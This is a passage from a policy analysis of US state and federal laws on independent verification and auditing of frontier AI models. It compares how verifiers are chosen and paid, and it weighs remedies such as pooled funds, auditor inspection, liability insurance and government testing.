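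The department can also withdraw approval if a verified model causes the harm that the verifier was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a serious flaw in the verifier's methods. This rule comes closest to Hadfield's idea of holding private regulators to an outcome. It could work for common harms such as leaks of personal data, but evidence from a rare catastrophe would arrive too late. The pilot's formal evaluation is due by the end of 2028, only 15 months after the pilot starts, so it may have few results to examine.

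### Compulsory audits in Illinois and proposals in Congress

Illinois is the only one of the three states that makes developers buy an audit. Its SB 315 covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. From 2028, they must also hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law. The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs. State officials can obtain the full report, and the developer has to publish a summary.

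These rules avoid two of New York City's problems, because a large developer cannot easily decide that the law does not cover it and cannot hide a bad audit from the state. But much of the audit concerns whether the developer kept to its own plan, so a developer that promises less has fewer ways to fail. Kalkar and colleagues also found that the law names no public body to decide who qualifies as an auditor. It requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of developers, but whether firms like Accenture meet that standard is open to dispute.

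Virginia has only asked a state commission to study whether verifiers would be useful. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would create a voluntary licence for verifiers that choose which risks to assess. The state could revoke the licence if a verifier lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.

In Congress, the bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act would require the largest developers to hire verifiers, licensed through the Commerce Department, to assess catastrophic risks every six months. The bill followed a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would have overridden some state laws and protected verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Such immunity might attract more firms to a risky new business, but it would also reduce the penalty for a lenient report.

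The table compares the laws and the federal bill, and "probably" marks inferences about who will pay. These inferences are based on the AI Frontiers essay, which predicts that developers will pay in Connecticut and under the federal bill, and on Illinois's requirement that developers hire the auditor.

| Law or bill | Who must be verified | Who chooses | Who pays | What independence means | Legal benefit |
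|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Developer | Developer may pay market rates | Developer has no control, and the fee cannot depend on the result | Court can consider the audit |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | Audited company | Audited company may pay a reasonable fee | No tie likely to impair judgement | None |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Nobody | Developer | Probably the developer | Outside body with its own conflict policy | Evidence in some private lawsuits |
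| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers, yearly | Developer | Probably the developer | Financial independence from developers | Meets a legal duty |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody (study only) | – | – | – | – |
| FRONTIER AI Act (proposed) | Largest developers, twice a year | Developer, from a licensed group | Probably the developer | Federal licence | Meets a legal duty |

Connecticut must also consider recognising other states' verifiers. Recognition would address a complaint from TechNet, a technology trade group, that companies will face conflicting state standards. But it could also let a verifier qualify in the most lenient state and work everywhere else.

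### Who campaigned for the laws

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, meaning in that state that it was the outside group behind the bill, and also promoted the Connecticut pilot. AB 1405 had no such sponsor. Its author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, promoted it herself, and industry associations opposed it in 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

The Omidyar Network (2026), which makes both grants and investments, wrote in support of the two California bills. Other supporters of SB 813 included privacy and child-safety groups and Eticas, an audit firm that could gain customers. The lists of supporters do not show who paid for the campaign. The Assembly committee's analysis names Fathom as the bill's sponsor but does not identify Fathom's donors, so legislators could not tell from it whether any donor stood to profit from a market in verification.

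Developers and their trade groups took different positions. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the Illinois law, and OpenAI called California's laws a step in the right direction, though it preferred a federal requirement. TechNet, a trade group, opposed SB 813. These differences make it hard to describe the laws as simply the industry's project.

Capture may be easier to see in the contents of future laws. Kalkar and colleagues cite a report that Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill. Under that draft, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Anthropic may sincerely believe such disasters matter most, but a verification industry built around them would have little reason to develop tests for biased hiring tools or bad medical advice.

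### Can a licence outweigh the developer's choice?

The main objection to these laws is that developers choose and pay their verifiers. SB 813 tries to limit this conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result. The ban stops developers from paying more for a favorable result, but Gujarat's auditors skewed their readings even without such fees, and competition for clients could make verifiers more lenient, as it seems to have done with credit rating agencies.

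A licensed verifier may lose all its customers at once if the state revokes its designation, so supporters can argue that it has more to lose. But Gujarat's auditors could lose their licences too, and a penalty deters little if nobody discovers the offence. SB 813 gives California's agency a yearly description of each verifier's methods but not the audits themselves, so the agency would have to rely on complaints or ask for more information.

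In a voluntary system, a developer that expects a bad result can also avoid verification. It might still want a credible certificate to show customers, which a verifier known for leniency could not supply. That incentive is strongest when the customers themselves would bear the harm, as when a bank buys a chatbot that might leak its data. It is much weaker when the danger is a pathogen that would mostly kill people who are not the developer's customers.

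Brundage and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an examiner's independence can depend on access as well as money. Each remedy below therefore also depends on whether the law gives the examiner a right to see what it needs.

### A pooled fund that assigns verifiers

Kalkar and colleagues would require developers to pay fees in advance into a compulsory fund, with higher fees for larger companies and more complicated assessments. The fund's administrator, whose governing body would include no developers or verifiers, would invite qualified verifiers to submit a plan for each job. A committee would rule out technically weak plans before comparing prices. The developer could object that a verifier had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not choose a replacement.

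The administrator would pay the verifier for completing agreed stages of work, regardless of the findings, which the administrator would not see. Part of the money would stay in a reserve for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original verifier could veto. These tests would be similar to the back-checks in Gujarat.

Some industries already pay for reviews or research without choosing who carries them out. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees that fund the government's reviews of their products. Carmakers and the Environmental Protection Agency jointly fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and uses independent committees to review its research.

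Kalkar and colleagues do not estimate the cost. If six developers each paid the $10 million to $50 million that Koivula and Tlaie suggested, the fund would have $60 million to $300 million. Companies that spend billions on computing could afford those payments, but a flat fee would hurt small companies, so the sliding scale matters.

The plan's biggest practical problem is that much of it does not exist yet. It needs separate bodies to designate verifiers, run the fund, certify individual evaluators and settle disputes over access. All of them would recruit from the same few hundred specialists. Kalkar and colleagues also propose barring verifiers from selling advice to the companies they examine, but a firm like Accenture, which sells a developer's products to other businesses, would need a separate rule.

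They propose an arbitrator to settle disputes over access, with decisions that bind both sides. They would also let a verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding records.

### Inspecting the verifiers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has inspected American financial auditors since the reforms that followed Enron. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but the board examines a selection of audits to see whether the auditors' work supports their conclusions. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through compulsory fees, and the SEC approves its budget.

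Kalkar and colleagues would likewise have the body that designates AI verifiers examine some assessments at random, along with the most important ones and those that had drawn credible complaints. A verifier whose conclusions were unsupported would have to repeat the analysis at its own expense, and one that kept failing could not take new work until the body had reviewed its designation.

The invented figures from earlier show how inspections and immunity from lawsuits could change an auditor's decision. Honesty cost the auditor an expected €3 million in lost work and the penalty for leniency was €40 million, so honesty was the better financial choice only if the chance of discovery exceeded 7.5 per cent, and it was 5 per cent. If a board inspected one audit in ten and caught half the hidden faults in those audits, the chance would rise to just under 10 per cent, which would make honesty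 the better choice. But if immunity from lawsuits cut the penalty to €15 million, the chance of discovery would have to exceed 20 per cent.

An inspection board would be easier to add to the existing laws than a pooled fund because developers could keep their verifiers. It would cost more than California's register, since its inspectors would have to understand the audits as well as list the auditors. It would also need copies of confidential evidence, which developers may resist sharing with another organisation.

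Inspectors are better at detecting poor testing than at noticing that a verifier tested for the wrong things. They could discover that a verifier skipped a test or ignored its results, but they might approve a careful assessment of a narrow set of risks because the verifier had done everything it promised.

### Compulsory insurance

The AI Frontiers essay recommends that governments require developers to carry liability insurance. If a court held a developer liable for harm its model caused, the insurer would pay up to the policy's limit. The insurer would therefore have its own money at stake when it judged the developer's safety, and could hire an evaluator to help set the premium.

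Suppose an insurer offers a developer $1 billion of cover and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance each year of paying the full amount. Its expected cost is $10 million a year. If the true chance is 3 per cent, the expected cost is $30 million, so an assessment that understated the risk this much would lose the insurer an average of $20 million a year. The insurer would therefore have good reason to pay for a strict assessment. The developer would cover the cost through its premium, but the evaluator's client would be the insurer.

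This incentive stops at the policy's limit. In a $50 billion disaster, the same insurer would still pay only $1 billion. It would have no financial reason to care whether an accident cost $1 billion or $50 billion, though laws on catastrophic risk are meant to prevent the larger one. Insurers also have no past claims of this kind to base prices on. Some already exclude AI from their policies, so a government that made insurance compulsory might have to provide some of the cover itself.

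Insurance also depends on people being able to sue and win. The presumption in the first version of SB 813 would have made it harder for victims to win against certified developers. That would have reduced insurers' losses and given them less reason to demand strict tests. A legislature that wants insurers to police AI should therefore be wary of also shielding developers from liability.

### Testing by the government

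The government can also do some of the testing itself. Under the Great American AI Act draft, a federal centre would have issued licences to verifiers, reviewed their reports and evaluated models itself. It could have checked the verifiers' results against its own. Kalkar and colleagues would separate testing models from overseeing verifiers, because a body that runs its own tests is poorly placed to judge its competitors.

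Full public testing would cost far more than the United States currently spends, but a government could start with a small team that retests a few privately verified models each year. The team could focus mainly on biological and cyber risks, where the government has secret information that vendors lack.

Government testers answer to politicians instead of developers, and the American centre has already stopped publishing its research. A law could require the centre to publish its findings, with a narrow exception for dangerous details, and give its director a fixed term. The centre would also need a legal right to test unreleased models, because under voluntary agreements developers decide whether to allow testing.

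The four remedies affect the three risks differently:

| Remedy | Conflict of interest | Lock-in | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | Verifier no longer risks its fee, but other business ties remain | Falls if the fund rotates verifiers and pays for shared tests | Shifts to whoever controls the assignments |
| Inspection | Leniency becomes riskier, but the developer still chooses | Little change | Falls if inspectors are not drawn mainly from the firms they inspect |
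| Compulsory insurance | Insurer loses money from leniency, up to the policy's limit | Could rise if insurers keep their tests and claims data private | Insurers and developers may both lobby for narrow liability |
| Public testing | No fees from developers | Government owns its tests, unless contractors supply them | Depends on political control and on where staff work next |

### What California could do without a new law

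California's agency can adopt some of these protections before the new system starts. SB 813 lets it write the criteria for verifiers, and AB 1405 lets it add independence standards for auditors. It could restore the year-long ban on taking a job with an audited company, stop auditors from selling advice to the companies they audit, and make verifiers submit a random sample of their full reports for inspection. It probably could not create a compulsory fund or assign verifiers, because SB 813 does not require developers to hire one.

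Large accounting firms might escape the stricter rules on independence. AB 1405 treats licensed accountants as meeting its independence requirements, including any that the agency adds, as long as they follow their own profession's standards. The state's accountancy board, rather than the agency, would investigate if KPMG or PwC broke the rules.
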